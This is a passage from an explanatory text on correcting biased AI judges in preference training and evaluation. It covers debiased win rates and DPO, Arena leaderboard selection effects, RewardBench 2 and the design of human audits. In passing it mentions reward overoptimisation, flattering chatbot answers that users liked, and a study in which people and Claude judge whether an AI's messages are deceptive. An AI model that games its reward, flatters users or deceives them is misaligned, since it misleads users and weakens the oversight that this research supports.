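Most of the gain comes from the first few thousand AI labels. With 25% disagreement, 500 extra AI labels make the 500 human labels worth about 570, 5,000 make them worth about 640, and 50,000 about 658. At the prices used earlier, 5,000 AI labels cost $50 and replace about 140 human labels, which would cost $700. The correction is therefore worth using even when the judge is mediocre, but the developer still needs hundreds of human labels.

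A biased judge can estimate the win rate more accurately than a very small sample of human labels. This judge has a bias of 7 points, and the typical error of a human average falls below that only at about 50 labels. A developer with 20 labels would usually get closer to the true win rate by trusting the judge, but would have no reliable way to know that its bias was only 7 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a different approach, which builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the 25% case, the judge picks the new model in 83.6% of the pairs where people do, and in 35.6% of those where they don't. The human win rate follows from these rates and the judge's overall rate:

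(62 − 35.6) / (83.6 − 35.6) = 55%

The two rates may well change from one chat model to the next, for instance because some judges favour models related to themselves, so a developer may not be able to reuse them. One version of the method lets the judge's performance differ between kinds of output.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction when every label is yes or no and people label a random sample. They then asked how large the gain can be when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, as often happens when a laboratory tests a new leading model.

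The theorem compares the model's true score, such as the share of its answers that people accept, with how often the judge agrees with people about those answers. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, ρ² is at most 0.5. The correction then reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many AI labels the developer adds.

Suppose, for example, that people accept 90 of a model's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. The model and the judge then each make ten mistakes. The table shows three ways the judge could make its ten.

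| Bad answers the judge catches | Good answers it rejects | Judge's acceptance rate | Value of 500 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80% | 900 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 620 |
| 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 98% | 520 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are wrong, so a rejection is only a rough sign of a bad answer. The correction helps much less in the middle row, where the judge has no overall bias, than in the top row, where it is 10 points too strict. This is because a developer can subtract a bias but can't recover information missing from the judge's labels.

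Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to the savings. If 5.3% of a model's answers are bad and a judge rejects 5.3% at random, the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time and has no bias, yet its labels are useless. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen at any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Model P answers those 80 correctly and 10 of the other 20, while model Q answers the same 80 correctly and 15 of the other 20. Their true scores are 90 and 95. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, P scores 90 because it shares ten of the judge's mistakes, and Q scores only 85 because it shares five. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but when Dorner and colleagues used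 its answers as the key, the ranking of the ten best models on a public leaderboard changed a great deal.

### When a stronger judge escapes the limit

The limit rises when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is less than 1, the limit is 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. The real gain may be much smaller.

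The theorem doesn't apply to either of the worked win rates above, because the judge's agreement (75% or 90%) is higher than the new model's win rate (55%). This is why 500 labels can be worth 1,410 in the second case. The theorem's premise rarely holds for close contests between two models, since a win rate near 50% reflects the opponent's strength and is a poor guide to how hard the judging is. The theorem is more relevant to tests of accuracy or safety, where a strong model may succeed 90% of the time.

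Dorner and colleagues also calculated the greatest possible gain on real data. On MMLU, the gain stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert comparisons of chat answers, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. The MT-Bench result is more informative about preference data because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

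Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues report that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%, and were only about 10% in a 2018 study that used older automatic metrics.

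Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem's limit depends on the gap between them. A laboratory can expect to save more expert labels when its best model judges a small, cheap model than when it judges its own successor. The savings can also be larger where judging is much easier than answering, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The same limit applies to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they evaluate, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

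### Which pairs people should label

The correction relies on a random sample, so it conflicts with methods that send people only the most doubtful or informative pairs. Suppose the judge has little bias on easy pairs but a lot on hard ones. If people label only the hard pairs, they will overestimate the judge's bias on the whole dataset.

A developer can still favour some pairs for human review, as long as every pair has a known chance of being chosen. A pair with no chance can't contribute to the correction. The human label for a pair with a 10% chance counts ten times, and the label for a pair with a 50% chance counts twice. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best chances for a given budget from estimated preference probabilities, which can come from an AI judge. A random draw then decides whether each pair goes to a person.

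Calibrating the judge beforehand doesn't fully solve this problem. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, warn that choosing informative comparisons changes the mix of pairs, which can expose bias that the calibration missed. A comparison that looks informative about people's preferences may mostly reveal the judge's bias. Their method estimates the human preferences and the judge's bias together, and chooses comparisons that are still informative about people's preferences after accounting for the bias. They tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges.

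Ranking many models from a few human labels is also difficult because one model may happen to win all its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives it an infinite score, since a higher score always fits the data better. *DIAL* (2026) combines the human labels with the verdicts of up to 21 AI judges. In its tests with few human labels, the labels alone often gave no finite ranking, while the combined method still worked well. Some tests used as few as 300 human labels on Chatbot Arena, 80 on MT-Bench and 60 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. Panels of six open models also worked, though human labels could improve the result less when the panel was weaker.

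### A corrected loss for training

A corrected win rate is a single number, but training needs a signal from every pair. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the loss used in DPO. Their debiased loss is

average loss with AI labels over N pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) over n pairs

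The weight w is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same source. Take the earlier example in which 80% of people prefer a concise answer A to a padded answer B, but the judge picks A only 30% of the time. Let L(A) be the loss when the label is A, and L(B) the loss when it is B. On average, the AI labels give

0.3 × L(A) + 0.7 × L(B)

and the difference between the AI and human losses is

−0.5 × L(A) + 0.5 × L(B)

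Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.8 × L(A) + 0.2 × L(B), which is exactly the average loss that human labels would have given.

The correction for a pair is zero when the person and the judge agree, and equals the score gap between the two answers when they disagree. In the earlier loss table, for instance, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 under one label and 2.13 under the other, a difference of 2. The correction therefore rewards the model for widening the gap in favour of the human choice.

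This reward for widening the gap has no upper limit, whereas the ordinary DPO loss levels off once the gap is large. A big model could in principle memorise a few hundred disagreements and keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps on them. Xia and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but a developer would have to watch for it and stop training in time.

### Reusing human labels on older answers

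The human-labelled answers may come from an older model, or from a public dataset, while the AI-labelled ones come from the current model. Xia and colleagues deal with this by setting w for each human-labelled pair to

(probability of answer 1 now / probability of answer 1 then) × (the same ratio for answer 2)

If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 4. Pairs that the current model would hardly ever write get a weight near zero.

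Small changes in a model can produce extreme weights. If the current model makes each token 1% more likely, an answer of 200 tokens becomes 7.3 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 54. A few pairs could then dominate the correction and make it unreliable. Reweighting can keep human labels usable after a small update, but it is unlikely to do so after a large one.

### What limits the trained model

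Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which here means how much human reward the trained model loses compared with the best model it could have become. Up to a constant, the regret is at most 1/(βε) times the sum of three terms:

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √(v/N) | Too few AI labels | More AI labels |
| √(v × disagreement / n) | Too few human labels to measure the judge's bias | More human labels, or a judge that agrees with people more often |
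| √disagreement × error in w | Wrong weights for answers from another source | Answers from the same source, or a known source model |

Here v measures how flexible the model is, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ε is a lower limit on the starting model's probabilities and on the weights.

The second term matters most for deciding how many human labels to buy. It doesn't contain N, so more AI labels can't reduce it. Halving the disagreement reduces it as much as doubling the number of human labels, and correcting a judge that almost always agrees with people takes very few human labels. The win rate behaves similarly. When the judge's bias is small, the variance of H − A is close to the disagreement rate, so in a close contest the unweighted correction starts to help once disagreement falls below about 25%.

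The result describes how the error changes but can't be used to predict its size. For a language model, v is huge, and 1/ε is extremely large because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. The guarantee also weakens as the developer lowers β, the penalty for drifting, because the bound includes a factor of 1/β.

Debiased DPO still assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences, but Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased IPO (identity preference optimisation), does not. The model in training writes an answer, the AI judge estimates how likely people are to prefer it to the starting model's answers, and the human labels correct that estimate. The method's regret depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so if either is small, the other does less harm. But the proof that it beats human labels alone assumes that the judge's probabilities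 get ever closer to people's as the data grow, which isn't true of a judge with a lasting bias.

### Tests with simulated AI labels

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues took a dataset with labels they treated as correct and flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a biased judge. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs, as if people had checked them. They compared ordinary DPO on this mixture, debiased DPO, and an "oracle" that had the correct label for every pair.

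For the sentiment task, a model with 125 million parameters learned to write positive film reviews. Its win rate is the share of 5,000 prompts on which a sentiment classifier rated its text as more positive than the starting model's. In the other tests, an AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the results for these tests at a low sampling temperature.

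| Task | "AI" labels | "Human" labels | Mixed labels | Debiased | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Random flips | GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Random flips | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the gap in every test. But random flips add noise rather than systematic bias. Flipping 40% of the labels still leaves the majority's choice ahead, whereas a judge that favoured padded answers could put the other answer ahead, so the tests with random flips can't show whether the method can correct such a judge. The sentiment result is even further removed from human preferences, because a model supplied the "human" labels and a classifier measured success.

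The last row is closer to real AI feedback because a small model with its own biases supplied the AI labels. It agreed with the larger model that stood in for people on only 62% of pairs. The correction closed about 60% of the gap between mixed labels and the oracle, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random flips. The two tests also used different answers and evaluators, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

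The experiments also don't include a model trained only on the 20% of pairs that had correct labels. Such a model might have done nearly as well as the debiased one, in which case the AI labels would have added little. Correcting the bad labels worked better than mixing them in uncorrected, but the results don't show how many human labels the correction saves.

On the sentiment task, debiased IPO had a win rate of 87.4%, compared with 79.9% for training on mixed labels and 96.4% for the oracle. Its advantage was less clear on summaries. At low temperature, it won 71.7% of comparisons, while an existing version of IPO without the correction won 73.1%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised the debiased method's win rate to 77.6%.

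### Dividing a labelling budget

Xia and colleagues fixed the share of human labels in advance. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a budget when people can supply two kinds of judgement. A person can work out the right label from scratch, or look at two AI-generated labels and say which is closer to the truth. The comparison is cheaper, and the AI labels count as free.

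Their test data consist of 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness from 1 to 25. GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model also rated each request. Suppose the two models give a request 10 and 12. A person who says that 12 is closer has ruled out ratings below 11, but the right answer could be 13 or 20. If both models are usually too low, comparisons alone cannot show by how much. Dong and colleagues prove that when exact labels contain information that comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of exact labels approaches zero.

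Comparisons can still be a good use of money. Suppose that, beyond what the AI labels already show, an exact label adds ten units of information and a comparison adds two. The developer should then buy some comparisons if an exact label costs more than five times as much. In general, some comparisons belong in the best mix whenever

cost of exact label / cost of comparison > information from exact label / information from comparison

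The method, called preference-calibrated active learning, uses an initial labelled sample to estimate these quantities. It then sets each case's probability of receiving an exact label, a comparison or neither. Dong and colleagues used it to estimate how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". With exact labels priced at 20 to 200 times the cost of a comparison, it gave narrower margins of error than spending the whole budget on exact labels. Its 90% intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time.

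The savings might be smaller in practice. The first stage used 1,000 labelled requests that didn't contribute to the final estimate, so a team with only a few hundred labels couldn't copy the design directly. Dong and colleagues also worked out each comparison of AI ratings from the human score instead of asking a person to make it. Every comparison was therefore correct, but a person choosing quickly between a 10 and a 12 would sometimes pick the wrong one.

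## Whether human judgement can still serve as the benchmark

A correction moves an AI judge's verdicts towards people's, so it helps only if people's verdicts are the right standard. All three views of preference training depend on that assumption at some point. Even a developer who trains entirely on AI feedback needs human votes or human-written reference answers to show that the training worked. Lambert observes that AI judges make scoring cheap, but people still have to create the benchmarks and reference labels.

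Human judgement is safest as a benchmark for matters of taste. If a developer wants to know which of two jokes people find funnier, people's answers are exactly what it needs to measure. But whether a calculation is correct or an AI agent is deceiving its user doesn't depend on what people think, so their judgements are only evidence, and a model may judge more accurately.

### Public voting on Arena

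On Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers from different models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and converts the results to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, listed a model only after it had received at least 1,000 votes. It showed high-scoring models and models with uncertain scores more often, and reweighted the votes to compensate. Users write new prompts every day, so a developer can't prepare by memorising a fixed set of answers.

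Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and did not have to publish the scores of those it dropped.

The highest of several scores partly reflects luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, and one copy scored 1,052 while the other scored 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer could have published only the higher score. That margin corresponds to a standard error of about 10 points. Among 27 identical models with errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on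 average.

Arena replied that the benefit is smaller, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the larger gains in the paper's simulation depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of votes, but can still rise several places where scores are close. By September 2025, the site's policy was to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release.

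Collecting new votes removes the luck in a variant's score, but any real difference between variants remains. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both strong on internal tests, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. If part of that gap is real, private testing helps a developer find the version that voters like best. That is useful if the developer's target is Arena's voters, but it makes the ranking a poorer guide to anything else. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place with a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version available to users.

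Developers also receive prompts from the votes on their models, and some receive far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got 30%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judge scores Arena Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have noticed the same gain.

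Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells tests to the companies it ranks. The two live experiments involved only four submissions, but simple statistics show that the problem they illustrate would affect any leaderboard that let developers hide their worse results.

### What the voters reward

Even an honest count of votes measures only what voters can notice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. It presents this as an interpretation rather than a measured result. According to The Decoder, one critic found small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" near the top of the leaderboard, while Claude 3.5, which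 he considered among the best for everyday use, ranked much lower.

One person's experience can't show how much style affects the ranking, but the GPT-4o episode, in which users liked flattering answers, shows that the worry is reasonable. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject can't easily tell a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one. Votes are therefore good evidence of which answers people like at first reading, but weaker evidence of correctness.

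### What RewardBench 2 measures

Developers choosing a reward model can't wait for thousands of votes on each candidate, so they usually use a benchmark with fixed answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and passes if the correct answer scores highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of these prompts. A reward model with an independent 80% chance of ranking the correct answer above each incorrect one would pass only 51% (0.8³).

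| Area | Prompts | How the researchers established the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks by people |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs checked the instruction, and people checked the rest |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked every item |
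| Staying on topic | 495 | A model altered the prompts to produce bad answers, and people checked the method |
| Several equally good answers | 102 | The researchers wrote and checked the items, with AI help |

The last area includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and give correct colours such as red and green similar scores.

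People did a great deal of checking for this benchmark but supplied very few preferences. Malik and colleagues deliberately tested correctness because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can recognise accurate, safe and relevant answers, but not that it can predict which of two good answers people would choose. Where two AI judges supplied the factual labels, the benchmark may also contain mistakes that both judges made.

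Researchers built RewardBench 2 partly because of leakage, in which test prompts end up in training data. The first RewardBench took many of its pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which developers also use to test finished chat models. If those prompts leak, scores on both kinds of test can rise without any general improvement. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the researchers checked for overlap with 20 common tests. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. Their scores on the two versions were also less closely related than those of models the researchers trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old test. The new prompts are now public, so both problems can recur.

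### Whether a benchmark score predicts training results

Malik and colleagues tested the predictions of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. First, the same language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, so the scores accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

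They then used 17 reward models to train the same chat model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data as the researchers' own reward models averaged 60.3. PPO produced roughly the same average as DPO with any reasonable, well-matched reward model, whether that reward model scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Benchmark scores were therefore useful for identifying poor reward models but not for ranking good ones.

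Some top-scoring reward models produced much worse chat models when the two came from different starting models, or when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

The two results probably differ because choosing among 16 existing answers leaves less room for overoptimisation than training does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports an even worse result for the first RewardBench, where higher scores among the best reward models correlated with worse chat models after training. Most of the tests in Malik and colleagues' experiments have answers that a program can check, and none asked people to compare the trained models. A developer can use a benchmark like RewardBench to discard weak reward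 models, but has to train a chat model and show people its answers to find out whether people prefer it.

### When agreement justifies an AI judge

Developers often justify an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. OpenAI made this case for GPT-4.1, which grades answers in HealthBench against physicians' criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 score of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro F1 is the average of this score for "met" and the equivalent score for "not met".

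The choice of measure matters because physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgements. A grader that always chose "met" would match 77% of those judgements, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was much higher, though well below 1.

Physicians are an imperfect standard for this comparison. They tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and to split over borderline ones. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement did not come from a few careless physicians. Physicians also disagree about borderline cases when they are not grading AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75% agreement on breast biopsies overall, but 48% on borderline cases.

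Agreement with people also becomes harder to interpret as the judge improves. Suppose every question has a right answer, and each person finds it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

An AI judge with the same accuracy will also agree with a person 68% of the time. A perfect judge will agree only 80% of the time, because the person is wrong on one question in five. A developer who treats the human label as correct would count all of these disagreements against the judge.

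Mistakes that people share are worse because they can make a less accurate judge score higher. If everyone gives the same wrong answers to 20% of questions, a perfect judge agrees with them 80% of the time, while a judge that has learned their misconceptions agrees 100% of the time. Agreement with people is therefore a sound test when the goal is to match their preferences, but factual questions also need reference answers established by other means.

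Preference leakage, described earlier, is a further problem when models from one family both supply the training labels and grade the results. In HealthBench, an OpenAI model grades answers from both OpenAI's models and their competitors. An agreement rate pooled across developers can't show whether the grader is more lenient towards OpenAI's models. Checking this would mean having physicians grade a random sample of each developer's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and comparing the grader's errors across developers.

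### Tasks that people judge badly

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well people perform on tasks similar to those in AI oversight. They assembled 3,957 questions with reference answers from eight datasets, covering deception, unsafe actions, cultural facts, reasoning and other subjects. They recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements, with and without AI help. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

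Without help, these committees were right on 62.5% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The similar totals hide many differences:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Always choosing the right source, when there was one, would raise accuracy to 78.0%. The next table shows the results for seven of the datasets, using only the questions held back for testing.

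| Task | People | Sonnet | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Is an AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| Which reply did the original user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% |
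| When should groups be treated differently? | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |

The result most relevant to preference data is that three strangers did no better than chance at identifying which of two replies the original user had preferred. They did not see the earlier conversation, which probably made the task harder. Even so, hired labellers may not reproduce the preferences of a model's users.

The last row, which comes from only 58 questions based on legal and medical sources, shows how a human audit can fail. Sonnet was right on 84.5% of them. Sonnet and the people were both right on 31.0% and both wrong on 8.6%, so they agreed on at most about 40%. A developer who audited Sonnet against these people's answers would reject a judge that was usually right.

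But people also caught mistakes that models missed. On one group of household tasks, they correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused an AI of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was a less useful check on Sonnet than people were. Its mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's, and it corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than people did on seven of the eight datasets.

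These figures don't show how people compare with AI in general. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, and excluded some on which a model scored above 95%. The raters were not specialists, and neither model was its developer's strongest. Experts might do better than these raters, and a stronger model might leave people fewer errors to correct.

### Finding the cases where people are right

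To benefit from people's corrections, a developer has to know when to trust them. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's, such as taking the human's when the model's confidence was low, or taking whichever answer had higher confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and method, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points lower than the human or the model alone, whichever was better. On all the test questions together, the best combination of Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect rule would have reached 79.1%.

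Confidence was a weak guide because models are sometimes consistently wrong. On some unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule never passed the question to a person. The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between its own answer and people's after reading only the question. Its instructions included detailed rules from an earlier study, among them a general preference for AI. These rules did not carry over to the new tasks, and the result was about a point worse than using AI alone.

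Mixed pipelines often depend on sending doubtful cases to people. This experiment shows that a developer can't assume people are right in the cases where an AI judge is unsure. The finding may not extend to ordinary preference labels, where RLTHF, for instance, reported gains from such routing.

### When AI helps the person who checks it

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI assistance as a possible remedy for people's weaknesses. In the first, Sonnet proposed three possible answers with reasons, in random order, and the person chose one. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

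| | Without help | Three suggestions | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed. People did better on questions that the model got right, but they corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes, where an independent opinion was most valuable. Often the right answer was among the suggestions on the screen. On the deception task, when Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong but another was correct, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the correct one only 11% of the time.

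In one example, people chose between two nearly identical replies about music and hormones. All three unassisted people chose the same reply as the original user. Three others saw Gemini's answers to smaller questions, including an answer that a film reference in one reply was irrelevant. All three chose the other reply. The film reference may have been relevant to the earlier conversation, which nobody could see.

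The study has weaknesses. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers separately and can't confirm that they assigned people at random. They tested each kind of help with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. On factual questions, the assistants could not search the web, but the models they were compared with could. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on web-search questions when people saw three suggestions.

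Shi and colleagues describe mixed results for other forms of help. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds faults in AI-written code, helped individual people perform better, but people and model together did no better than the model alone. Debate, in which two models argue for different answers, helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In an earlier fact-checking study, people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Skywork's annotators, who also used search engines and chatbots, produced more useful labels than people without these tools.

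Giving people evidence therefore looks like a more promising way to help them than giving them an answer. In an audit, it is safest to record a person's own judgement before providing assistance. The developer can then measure how accurate the final answers are and how often the assistance led people to abandon a correct one.

### Designing an audit

These failures suggest some rules for checking an AI judge against people.

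1. **Fresh answers.** The current model writes new answers to recent prompts, so that the audit covers its present faults.
2. **Random choice.** A program draws pairs at random, so that the audit also covers the judge's confident mistakes.
3. **Blind labels.** People see the answers in random order, without the models' names or the judge's verdict.
4. **Separate strata.** The developer audits each kind of task, or stratum, on its own, such as medical advice, creative writing and conversations in Hindi.
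5. **A decision in advance.** The developer writes down which result will count as a failure and what will happen next.

Sampling each type of question separately matters because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a judge agrees with people 80% of the time on every type of question, and its agreement then falls to 60% on medical questions, which make up a tenth of the total. Overall agreement falls only to 78%, and detecting that change would take about 3,200 comparisons. Fewer than 40 would be enough in a sample of medical questions alone.

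The labellers and the question they are asked should also suit the stratum. Ordinary users can judge jokes, but a medical audit needs physicians, and a factual one needs reference answers wherever possible. A few questions with known answers in each batch would show how reliable the labellers are. Having two people label some of the pairs would help explain a fall in agreement between the judge and the labellers. If people also agree with one another less than before, the answers in the new pairs may be harder to tell apart, and the judge may not have become worse.

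### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose a judge should agree with people at least 80% of the time, and the developer wants to notice if agreement falls to 75%. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.75, the number of comparisons needed is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

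which is (0.784 + 0.364)² / 0.0025, or about 530. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The table gives the size for other falls, with the cost at $5 per human label.

| Agreement falls from 80% to | Comparisons per stratum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | $700 |
| 75% | 530 | $2,650 |
| 78% | 3,210 | $16,050 |

With 530 comparisons, the alarm goes off if the judge agrees with people on fewer than 406 or more than 442 of them. An unexpected rise also needs an explanation, because the labellers may have started to consult a chatbot.

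The calculation uses 80% as a fixed requirement. If 80% is instead an estimate from an earlier audit, it has its own error, and the developer needs about 1,090 comparisons in each of the two rounds. The formula also requires independent comparisons, so 530 labels on variations of a few prompts would give the developer much less information.

With five strata, there is also about a 12% chance that at least one will show a false fall in any round. After a first failure, the developer could buy another 530 labels and stop using the judge for that kind of task only if the second sample also fails. The chance of two false falls in a row in a given stratum is about 1 in 1,600. But the developer would miss more real problems, because a judge whose agreement had fallen to 75% would fail both samples only about 64% of the time.

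The rate at which a judge agrees with people doesn't show which way it is biased. But the developer can also use the same human labels on randomly sampled items to make the correction described earlier, and so estimate both how often the judge disagrees with people and how far off its win rates are.

### Why auditing is cheap but never finished

Five strata need 2,650 human labels, whether the judge labels 100,000 pairs or 100 million. At $5 each, those labels cost $13,250. Expert labels would cost more, but the number needed would stay the same.

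But audit results, like training comparisons, become outdated when the model, the judge or users' requests change. Auditing five strata for each of 15 model generations, the number Meta released for its AI characters, would cost about $200,000.

Old audit labels also become less reliable for audits when developers use them to make choices. Suppose a team tries 27 equally good judge prompts on the same 530 comparisons and keeps the one that agrees with people most. That prompt's measured agreement will be about 3.5 points too high, for the same reason that the luckiest of 27 identical models would score too high on Arena. The error could hide most of a five-point fall in agreement. The team can keep using those labels for development, but it needs new ones for the next audit.

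## Whose preferences the labels represent

An audit shows how well an AI judge agrees with the people who took part in the audit, but those people may want different things than the model's users do. Training labels have the same problem. Anthropic-HH, which supplied the human labels for several of the experiments above, came from only 115 annotators.

### One reward model for a divided group

Suppose 60% of people want answer A to a prompt and 40% want answer B. As in the earlier example about dates, a small β turns a modest majority into near-certainty. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the fully trained model gives A 98% of the time, so the 40% who want B nearly always get A.

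It is reasonable for a model to nearly always give A if everyone slightly prefers it, but if people are split into two firmly opposed camps, doing so ignores one of them. The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to record who gave each label and collect several labels from each person.

The make-up of the labelling panel matters most when opinion is close to even. Suppose 55% of a product's users want A, but only 45% of its labellers do. With β = 0.1, a model trained on labels from the users would give A 88% of the time, while one trained on the panel's labels would give it 12% of the time.

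### How much disagreement is error

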